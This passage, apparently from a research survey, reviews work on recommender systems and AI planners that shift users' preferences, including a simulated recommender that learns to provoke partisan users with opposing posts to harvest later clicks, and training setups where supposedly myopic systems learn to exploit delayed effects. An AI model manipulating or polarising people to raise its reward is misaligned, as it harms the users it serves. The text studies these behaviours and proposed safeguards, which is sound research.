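where EU_θ is the expected total by the scores of a person in state θ. The system then picks a policy from those that pass, avoiding any that it could improve for one version of the person without making another worse off. One example concerns Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't say which, and a developer who told the assistant to choose the quicker change would send Taylor in the cheap direction.

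Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues also regard this as its main weakness, since a single version of the person can block a change by preferring inaction. Inaction always passes the first test, but Taylor's case shows that it isn't always the final choice. How often the rule recommends inaction therefore depends on how often a person's possible selves disagree, which neither paper measures.

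### What counts as doing nothing

Influence incentives and several of the eight objectives depend on a comparison with inaction. Inaction is harder to define for a feed than for a chatbot, because a chatbot can stay silent but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by upvotes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They could also have compared the recommender with a chronological feed, a random feed or no feed at all.

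The choice of what counts as inaction can reverse which algorithms count as influencing the user. Suppose Bob's friends often post conspiracy theories, and a chronological feed would lead him to believe them. If the chronological feed counts as inaction, an algorithm that hides those posts is influencing Bob and one that passes them on is not. If having no feed counts as inaction, the opposite is true.

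If the baseline is the chronological feed, constrained real-time reward would forbid the algorithm from protecting Bob, because doing so would alter his "natural" course. ParetoUD would also have the system deliver the conspiracy theories, because hiding them would be worse by influenced Bob's scores and so not unambiguously desirable. A rule that stops the system from changing people can therefore leave them exposed to change from every other source. Carroll and colleagues argue that comparing with inaction is still useful in theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

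### Telling good influence from bad

People often want help changing, and an AI tutor or therapist that never changed anybody would be useless. The paper's counterpart to Bob is Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she is energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

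Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's. Each person has two cognitive states, returns to the original one if the system does nothing, and wants opposite policies in the two states. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The objectives that leave natural Bob alone also leave Diana alone, while real-time and final reward nudge Diana but also convert Bob. Only privileged reward can treat them differently, because the designer decides in each case which version of the person to trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence. They concede that a fuller description of the two situations might separate them, but think it would be very difficult to get all the relevant information from people.

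The same difficulty appears in the ethics of nudging. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test because he approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew's stricter proposal requires the person's approval both before and after. It would rule out Bob's conversion, but also the nudge that Diana would later be glad of.

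Separating beliefs from preferences could help. Bob changes because he comes to believe false things, while Diana can become energetic without being deceived. Carroll and colleagues mention that each step could be scored as the person would score it if their beliefs were correct. Influenced Bob's enthusiasm would then earn no credit if it rested on a false theory. Somebody would still have to decide which theories are false, which would be hardest on the political questions where people most suspect manipulation.

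Kanwal and Tran also model beliefs separately from preferences, and they divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They propose that a system should improve the person's well-being only within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at a given step, the system must satisfy

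Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh, summed from t = 0 to T,

where γ is a discount factor, sₜ here combines the state of the world with the person's beliefs, and ε_coh is the most conflict that the designer allows. Another limit concerns later endorsement: at the end of the interaction, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

Neither of these limits would reliably protect Bob. A thoroughly converted Bob might have less inner conflict than an unconverted Bob who is curious about conspiracy theories and ashamed of it. He would also endorse his conversion, since the endorsement test, like final reward, uses the judgement of the person the system has produced. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs. A tight limit could protect Bob, but it would also restrict how much a tutor could teach or a trainer could help.

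*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a different standard. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. Bob can return to his natural state after one step of inaction, while the person in Theorem 1 can never return. Because the standard requires commitments to be revisable, the permanent change is worse even if both people are equally satisfied. This also suggests that developers could measure how easily people change their minds again after they stop using the system.

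People's judgements also change without any influence from AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment methods should treat legitimate changes differently from instability. If somebody's later answers reflect careful deliberation, a developer could give them more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, the developer should use methods that tolerate noise. To choose between these approaches, the developer needs to know why the person's answers changed, which the scores alone don't show.

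Research on AI companions shows why a developer's choice of signal for the person's score matters. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reported that over time people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI sought a relationship moderately. If a developer counted each return visit as a high score, these people would appear increasingly satisfied, even though their own ratings of the conversations would be falling. A planner rewarded for return visits would then have reason to deepen the attachment despite the decline in enjoyment.

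## Simulated recommenders that polarise their users

Carroll and colleagues' theory of influence incentives assumes a planner that starts with an accurate model of how its user will change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender can learn how users change by trial and error and then use what it learns. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

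### The path from a recommendation to a later click

Their argument starts with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for the other variables. A simple diagram of a recommender has circles only for what the platform records, such as past recommendations and clicks.

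Kasirzadeh and Evans show why this is incomplete with two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the photos. The platform has identical records for them, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the opinions that the platform can't observe. What people read can change those opinions, which creates a path:

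recommendation → user's later opinions → later clicks → later reward.

A path like this is necessary for what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea with a thought experiment, which supposes that the system could choose its effect on the user's opinions separately from all its other effects and asks whether that choice would matter to its reward. The path doesn't show how strong any such incentive is or which change in opinion it favours, because the arrow from recommendations to opinions is the same whether people more easily become hostile or friendly.

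Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a system can learn and tampering that it exploits. Tampering is learnable when the path exists and the system takes delayed effects into account. The system exploits it when its trained policy uses the path. They argue that tampering is learnable in nearly all leading designs for reinforcement learning recommenders. They ran a simulation to find out whether a system would exploit it.

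### Profile, provoke, harvest

The simulated recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click, and its discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. There are five types of user. The strong-left user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on centrist and right-wing posts with probability 0.1 each. The moderate-left user's probabilities, in the same order, are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. Two right-wing types mirror these, and a centrist clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2 each.

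In the simulation, opposing posts strengthen a partisan user's lean. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a "polarisation factor", and the reverse applies to right-wing users. The formal definition in Appendix B requires only that the factor average more than 1. In the experiment, Kasirzadeh and Evans drew it at random from between 1.01 and 1.10, for an average of 1.055, and capped the click probabilities at 0.75.

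They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They chose its simplest form because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas the neural-network version used in industry might have settled on a harmless policy and missed a better, manipulative one. The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three phases:

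1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on.
3. For the rest of the session, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three phases on types of partisan user that were not in its training. But no post could change the centrist's click probabilities, and the recommender showed that user posts in proportion to their initial preferences.

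### What the strategy earns

Suppose the recommender already knows it is dealing with the strong-left user. Showing 30 left-wing posts, each with a click rate of 0.4, would give 12 expected clicks. At the average polarisation factor, the best plan is to show 11 right-wing posts first, for a total of about 14.8 clicks. Ten right-wing posts would raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 0.68. If they raised it to the cap of 0.75, the ten right-wing posts would give 1 click at a rate of 0.1 and the remaining 20 left-wing posts would give 15, for a total of 16.

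Each provocation gives up clicks now to gain more later. The first right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3 and adds 0.022 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing post, so it increases total expected clicks only if at least 14 left-wing posts follow. The polarisation in this simulation comes from planning, because a recommender that looked fewer than 15 posts ahead would gain no clicks by provoking this user, and one that maximised only immediate clicks would never do it.

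The figure of 14.8 overstates the real gain, because the recommender first had to find out who the user was. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks to the source with the best results. The two earned similar rewards, and a rough calculation for the strong-left user shows why. The manipulative policy earns about 11.8 clicks if it uses seven posts for profiling, eight for provocation and 15 for collecting clicks. The crude policy earns about 11.7 if it identifies the right source, partly because it shows a few provocative posts by accident.

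Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because repeated training runs kept arriving at the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done almost as well. It also means a designer could rule out the manipulative policy without losing many clicks.

### A cheap direction that depends on the user

Here, left-wing users are easier to move further left and right-wing users further right. If equal numbers on each side move equally far, the average opinion stays the same, so a platform that monitored only the average would miss the shift.

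The simulation assumes an extreme asymmetry in how users' beliefs change. Opposing posts always strengthen a user's lean, agreeable posts leave it unchanged, and nothing weakens it, including time. The recommender could therefore only push partisans outwards or leave them alone. The experiment shows that a planner can find and use an easy direction to raise its reward, but not that it would prefer an easy direction to a harder one.

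Kasirzadeh and Evans based the simulated users' response on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. But in Guess and Coppock's experiments, people on both sides tended to move towards the evidence they were shown. If right-wing posts made left-wing users even slightly more moderate, the strategy in the second phase would lose clicks both while showing them those posts and afterwards. The simulation measures only clicks, not attitudes, although Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably.

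The planner in this simulation polarised people to get clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on the same work, makes belief change itself the goal. Sparr designed rewards to encourage manipulation, with one agent meant to polarise users and another meant to depolarise them. An operator with such a goal would have a reason to push users in the easy direction even if doing so were not profitable.

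### Users who are drawn to what they like

Polarisation requires no planning if people move towards posts they already enjoy. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied this pattern, known as biased assimilation. They represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for an item, p·q, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. After seeing item q, the user's new tastes point in the direction of

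p + η(p·q)q,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. If p·q is positive, the user moves towards the item. If it is negative, the user moves away.

When a recommender shows the same item repeatedly, the tangent of the angle between the user and the item is divided by 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60° from an item is 34° away after ten showings and 14° away after 20. A user who starts more than 90° away moves towards the opposite pole instead, so repetition alone can't win over someone who dislikes the item. The recommender can still win over a user who starts 120° away by first showing another item halfway between the user and the original. After 12 showings of that item, the user is less than 90° from the original, so showing the original will now draw them towards it.

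Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can easily keep such users happy by picking any item they like even slightly and showing it forever. Compared with a perfect match from the start, it loses only a fixed total amount of liking, however long the user stays. With η = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.85 for an item 30° away and 4.5 for one 60° away.

All destinations are equally rewarding in the end, so the easiest one to reach is the best choice, as it was on the ladder when both ends gave the same reward. But the advantage is small. Over 1,000 showings, the farther item would become the better choice if it were worth only about 0.4% more per showing, perhaps because it brought in more advertising revenue.

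In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender that considers only the user's immediate response behaves much like one that plans ahead, because the item that pleases the user most today also persuades the user fastest. This is the main difference from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender had to give up clicks before it could polarise someone. If real people respond as Dean and Morgenstern assume, shortening a recommender's planning horizon would not protect them.

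Showing users the closest available item does not keep their tastes stable either, because they drift until their tastes match it. Across many users, this reduces the variety of tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They propose showing a random mix of items on different sides of the user's tastes. If those tastes lie midway between two items 60° apart, showing each item half the time makes the pulls cancel on average. The method works only if the catalogue contains suitable items and each new item affects the user less than the last. The recommender also has to know the user's starting tastes or infer them from the user's changing reactions.

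In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) at Harvard and Facebook reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic recommender. It learns a user's tastes from their reactions and favours items with high predicted scores, without planning ahead. The simulated users are slightly more likely to enjoy well-matched items than the recommender predicts, and slightly less likely to enjoy badly matched ones. As the recommender learns from these reactions, its predictions become more extreme, which strengthens the pattern. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the process has no stable resting point. When the features that describe the items are uncorrelated, every score that starts above zero keeps rising and every score that starts below zero keeps falling.

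Their simulations also included problematic items, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. For users with some initial affinity for these items, the chance of seeing one kept growing, however rare the items were. Harmless items that matched these users' initial tastes led them to the problematic ones. This route resembled the detour in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and no component of the recommender had planned it.

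Kalimeris and colleagues then tried to weaken the loop on Facebook's real video recommender. They identified users who had seen a lot of videos with borderline nudity, meaning that these made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and left a control group of the same size alone. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of the videos and interacted with content up to 2% more. The drift towards these videos therefore did not help engagement, at least among heavily exposed users. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

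### Planning that enters through the training method

A system built to pursue only immediate reward can still learn to change its users for the sake of later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own input data. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, making their interests more predictable, or driving away the users it predicts badly. Driving users away can make a platform's audience more extreme without changing anybody's mind.

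They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would respond to it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance because the system never receives data on the delayed effects of its choices.

To test what hides an incentive, Krueger and colleagues had systems repeatedly play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each against its own previous move. In any round, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but a system that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The systems were meant to maximise only the current round's reward, and with ordinary training they defected as intended.

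The behaviour changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, supposedly myopic systems often learned to cooperate. Q-learning also sometimes failed to produce myopic behaviour, even without competition between copies. In three of five runs, a system that gave no weight to the future still cooperated 80–90% of the time, because it attributed the benefits of its previous move to its current one.

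A company selects in a similar way when it tests several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the one with the most activity. Each version may choose posts only for their immediate effect, but the company's choice favours effects that build up over weeks. The relevant time horizon is therefore the longest one in the whole process, including decisions about which version to keep.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which users grow more interested in whatever topic it shows them and use the platform more if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The additional change in interests appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that researchers who test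 only weak systems may miss a problem that stronger ones have.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the recommenders between groups of users, so none benefits from its own influence. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed that, before releasing a recommender, designers estimate how it would change people. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current preferences from these choices and predicts how those preferences would change under a different recommender.

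Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, from 0° to 360°, and all users start near 130°. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Their choices are especially predictable near 80°, which is 50° from where they start, and even more predictable near 270°, which is 140° away. The recommender does better with predictable users because it can more reliably get them to choose what suits them.

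Carroll and colleagues compared each recommender's effects with two sets of "safe" preferences: those that users had at the start, and those that they would have developed if they had seen random items. They then trained new recommenders on a combined objective,

engagement + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences,

with equal weights. The last two terms measure how much the user would have liked the chosen items with the safe preferences. The table shows the average totals when the researchers gave the recommenders access to the true simulated users.

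| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, combined objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planner, combined objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner moved nearly all users to one region of the circle, and the myopic recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly. Users who saw random items drifted towards the opposite region. Judging by the scores, the planner's destination was near 270°. Items suited to 80° would have scored about 0.64 each under the users' initial preferences, but the planner's total under those preferences was close to zero. The planner therefore moved users against their natural drift, to a region that was farther away but gave a higher reward, which makes this the clearest case among these simulations of reward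 outweighing ease.

The combined objective kept users much closer to the safe preferences. Engagement under the planner fell by about 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The new planner improved on the other two measures partly because it was trained to maximise them. The result shows that a planner can avoid the shifts a designer specifies, but not that the designer has specified the right ones.

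In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained planners inside that model, the planner with the combined objective still scored far higher than the ordinary one on the true sum of the three measures, at 15.52 compared with 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the ordinary planner's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that manipulative planner look much less harmful than it was. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the results can't show how common such settings are.

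### Removing the path from the objective

A penalty requires the designer to decide which changes are acceptable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to avoid this by removing the system's incentive to change people. They call a variable "delicate" if, like political beliefs, it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Their system scores an action only by the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate variable. The calculation assumes that the user's opinions develop as they would have under some default behaviour.

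The default for the strong-left user could be that their opinions don't change. The system would then evaluate left-wing posts at the original click rate of 0.4, so the plan of ten right-wing posts and 20 left-wing ones would score 1 + 8 = 9. Thirty left-wing posts would still score 12, so provoking the user would no longer raise the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The modified agent takes the long one, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. But if the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short route. Similarly, a modified recommender would not polarise users on purpose, but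 it would adapt to users who became polarised in some other way.

In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. The interests still drifted because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

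Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning unlikely to change for the worse when no system is trying to change it. If the post that most interests a user also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise would still be rewarded for showing it. The method would block the provocation phase in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but it offers little protection to the users in Dean and Morgenstern's model, because ordinary good recommendations are enough to polarise them.

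In practice, the designer also needs a causal diagram of the user and a way to observe opinions, and must decide what counts as delicate. For effects that last more than one step, experiments alone cannot measure how much of the reward passes through the user's opinions. A simulation can, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that engineers can easily adapt existing protections against tampering to recommenders. They suggest combining several models. The combined system would plan for other interests, such as those of content creators or society, but the part that represents the user's engagement would not use reinforcement learning. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the company would also have to check how it chooses between versions of the combined system.

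### Other assumptions about users

Only some closed-loop models, in which recommendations change opinions and opinions change later recommendations, predict polarisation. Under De Pasquale and colleagues' toy rule, a recommender rewarded for engagement moves everybody to the same end of the opinion scale. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender with the same goal moves left-wing and right-wing users apart. The outcome depends on how users respond to recommendations and which opinions increase engagement.

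The content available to a simulated recommender also affects how it influences users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes an early model by Rossi and colleagues with a single user and two articles, one at each extreme of a topic. Recommendations made the user's opinion more extreme, which increased engagement. However, the recommender had no moderate articles to recommend.

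Davidson and Ye modelled many users and a range of positions, with short-video apps such as TikTok in mind. The simulated users can like a video, dislike it or do neither, and the longer they watch it, the more it affects their opinion. The recommender uses each person's past reactions and viewing times, and can also favour videos that are popular across all users. Populations that began with neutral opinions were more likely to become polarised, while those that were already polarised did not become more so. Offering many different positions did little to change opinions. When there were only a few positions, including neutral content reduced polarisation.

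Favouring viral videos also reduced polarisation and extreme opinions. This runs against the common worry about viral content, but it makes sense in a model where personalisation separates people, because a video that everyone sees gives them something in common. The model does not assume that viral videos are angrier than others, and the effect could be different if they were.

Most of these simulations also assume that people look at whatever the recommender shows them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, notes that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. It contrasts this with records of real users, which suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through links from other websites.

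Real users can also leave, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation everybody stays for all 30 posts, including a long run of posts they dislike. If each right-wing post instead gave the strong-left user a 3% chance of closing the app for good, one right-wing post followed by 29 left-wing posts would get slightly fewer clicks than the 12 from left-wing posts alone, and more right-wing posts would reduce the total further. A planner maximising clicks would therefore not polarise this user, even with an exact model of how to do it.

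## Negativity and outrage in feeds ranked by engagement

Upworthy's headline tests provide evidence from real readers, whereas simulations depend on their designers' assumptions about what users click. The site's editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed each one to a random share of visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* analyses 22,743 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 headlines in total. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%.

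These are relative changes to a low click rate. Readers clicked 5.7 million times on 370 million views, or about 1.5% of the time, so one more negative word brought roughly one extra click per 2,800 views. Because editors chose the words, the more negative headlines may also have differed in other ways that the analysis could not fully adjust for. But every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so the effect can't be explained by bad events being more newsworthy.

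### How ranking magnifies a small edge

No single Upworthy trial was large enough to detect this effect. Detecting a 2.3% difference reliably takes about two million views of each version, but the average headline in the trials that passed the study's filters had about 3,800. The editors used slightly more positive words than negative ones, so they don't seem to have acted on the pattern. A large social network collects two million views quickly, and its ranking model pools reactions to millions of posts, so the model can detect a preference that is too weak for an editor to notice.

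Ranking posts by predicted clicks then exaggerates the preference. Suppose two posts differ only by one negative word, and the model correctly predicts click rates of 1.53% with the word and 1.50% without it. If the feed has one free slot, the negative post always fills it and gets all of the views, even though its click rate is only 2.3% higher.

Most posts differ in many other ways, which dilutes the effect of negative wording. In the filtered Upworthy trials, the mean click rate was 1.39% and the median was 1.07%. If click rates followed a lognormal distribution with that mean and median, one extra negative word would make a headline about 9% more likely to reach the top 1%, and three would make it about 28% more likely. Ranking amplifies the effect more when more posts compete for each slot, and when the ranking model has little other information to distinguish them.

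A negative headline gets its extra click immediately, so a ranker that optimises only for immediate clicks will favour it. This requires no planning, unlike the provocation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

The trials measured only clicks, so they show an asymmetry in attention but not in response. Researchers have to ask people how they feel to find out whether hostile content also changes their attitudes.

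### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting about ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. For each user, they compared the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen, collected by a browser extension, with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

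The tweets the algorithm selected were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity towards the reader's political opponents. The largest difference was in anger, which was 0.47 standard deviations higher overall and 0.75 higher among political tweets. The pattern was the same when a language model, rather than the users, labelled the tweets.

After reading the algorithm's political tweets, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and 0.08 better about their own. They reported these reactions moments after reading each tweet, and the hostility people feel just after reading an insult aimed at their opponents may fade within hours. The audit shows that Twitter's ranking selected tweets that push feelings in a hostile direction, but not that users ended the month more hostile.

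Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether new rankings keep users coming back. Users reported 0.12 standard deviations more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. If this testing selects for long-term satisfaction, the effect was too weak to prevent the increase in anger.

Users did not particularly want the hostile tweets either. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The ranking therefore matched people's behavior better than their stated preferences, and the gap was widest for politics.

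The comparison probably understates the algorithm's total influence. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, and authors learn to write what the algorithm rewards, so some of its effects had already reached the chronological feed.

### A simulated feed that learns its users' bias

*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) simulates how a ranker comes to favour negative posts, which an audit of one moment cannot show. Most of the simulation's parameters come from records of French political Twitter in autumn 2021. Each simulated user scrolls through a feed and stops at random to read messages, with a higher chance of stopping at negative ones. After reading a message, the user is more likely to share it if its author has similar opinions. The user's opinion then moves a fraction of the way towards the author's.

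Chavalarias and colleagues compared three versions of a recommender with a chronological feed. Each version starts with no information about negativity bias, learns to predict which messages each user will share, and puts those at the top. The first uses only whether messages are negative and how often the user has shared negative ones before. The second uses only popularity, including how often the user has shared messages by the same author. The third uses both kinds of information.

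Their measure of "algorithmic negativity bias" is

Γ = negative share of what the user sees / negative share of what the user's contacts post.

A Γ of 1 means that negative messages make up the same share of the feed as of the contacts' messages. If 40% of the contacts' messages are negative and Γ is 1.26, about 50% of what the user sees is negative. The version based only on negativity averaged 1.26, while the chronological feed stayed at about 1.

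Chavalarias and colleagues also stress that some users saw more than three times their share of negative messages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ratios above 3.5 occurred for 2.6% of users with the recommender that used only negativity and for 3.1% with the chronological feed. Most of these extreme cases are therefore more likely to come from chance, or from contacts who rarely post anything negative, than from the recommender.

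Any preference for negative messages was enough to overexpose users to them, and varying the strength of that preference barely changed the amount of overexposure. This is probably because feeds sort messages, and when two messages differ mainly in tone, a slight preference and a strong one put them in the same order. If so, making people a little less drawn to bad news would do little to change what their feeds contain.

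In this model, negativity and polarisation also had different causes. An attention asymmetry filled the feed with negative messages, while opinions moved apart because users were shown people they already agreed with. The recommender that used only negativity left opinions no more fragmented than the chronological feed did. Fragmentation increased with the two recommenders that used popularity, and their most informative input was how often the user had previously shared messages by the same author.

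The bias also affected who became influential. Two months into a separate run that began with a random network, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the 1% most shared accounts as in the whole population. Users who never posted anything negative had disappeared from that top group under all three recommenders. Negative users gained disproportionate influence even with the chronological feed, because people were still more likely to stop and read their posts.

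Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement "necessarily" leads to overexposure to negative messages. This follows from the rules of their simulation, in which negative messages always attract more readers. Whether it holds for a real platform depends on what its users prefer, which may vary with the subject and the kind of engagement.

### Likes that teach outrage

Engagement affects the people who write posts as well as those who read them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether likes and shares train people to express more outrage. They built a classifier for moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about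 the confirmation hearings of the American judge Brett Kavanaugh, and the other half about an airline that had dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane.

If the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled on one day, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. At that rate, someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day would add about one more every four days. The estimate controls for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. It is still observational, so a scandal that grows over several days could increase both likes and outrage. Brady and colleagues addressed this by controlling for events on particular days. They also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter, which supported the idea that likes and shares encourage outrage.

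The effect was fairly specific to outrage. Feedback for negative tweets in general had a smaller effect on the politically engaged group, and Brady and colleagues detected no effect on the other group. The outrage effect was also weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned most of what their audience rewards. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, depended less on feedback and seemed to copy the people around them.

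Brady and colleagues' results are weak evidence that outrage is easier to learn than to unlearn. If it were, extra likes would raise outrage more than missing likes would lower it, and only one of the two groups gave any sign of this. Among people who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, outrage rose after more feedback than usual and fell after less. Among those who had tweeted about the airline, it rose after more feedback, but less feedback had no reliable effect.

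They also measured what people wrote, which can differ from what they felt. Someone can learn that furious posts do well without becoming angrier. The difference hardly matters to other readers, who see the posts either way. When a ranker favours outrage, people who post it get more likes and write more of it, which gives the ranker more outrage to promote. This changes people's behaviour over weeks, although the ranker selects each post only for the next reaction.

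### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri, who then ran the feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) as making it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Company memos also show a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from them that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site.

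The memos describe a points system for measuring success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. A furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one. Hagey and Horwitz describe a post by the publisher BuzzFeed about things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or other commenters. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

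Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had reduced time on the site by roughly 5%. But in tests that August, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. The company was thus willing to accept less time on the site now to keep users later. It chose this longer-term objective by comparing versions of the feed, much like the selection between recommenders that Krueger and colleagues studied. Nothing in the memos suggests that the ranking software itself planned around anyone's attitudes.

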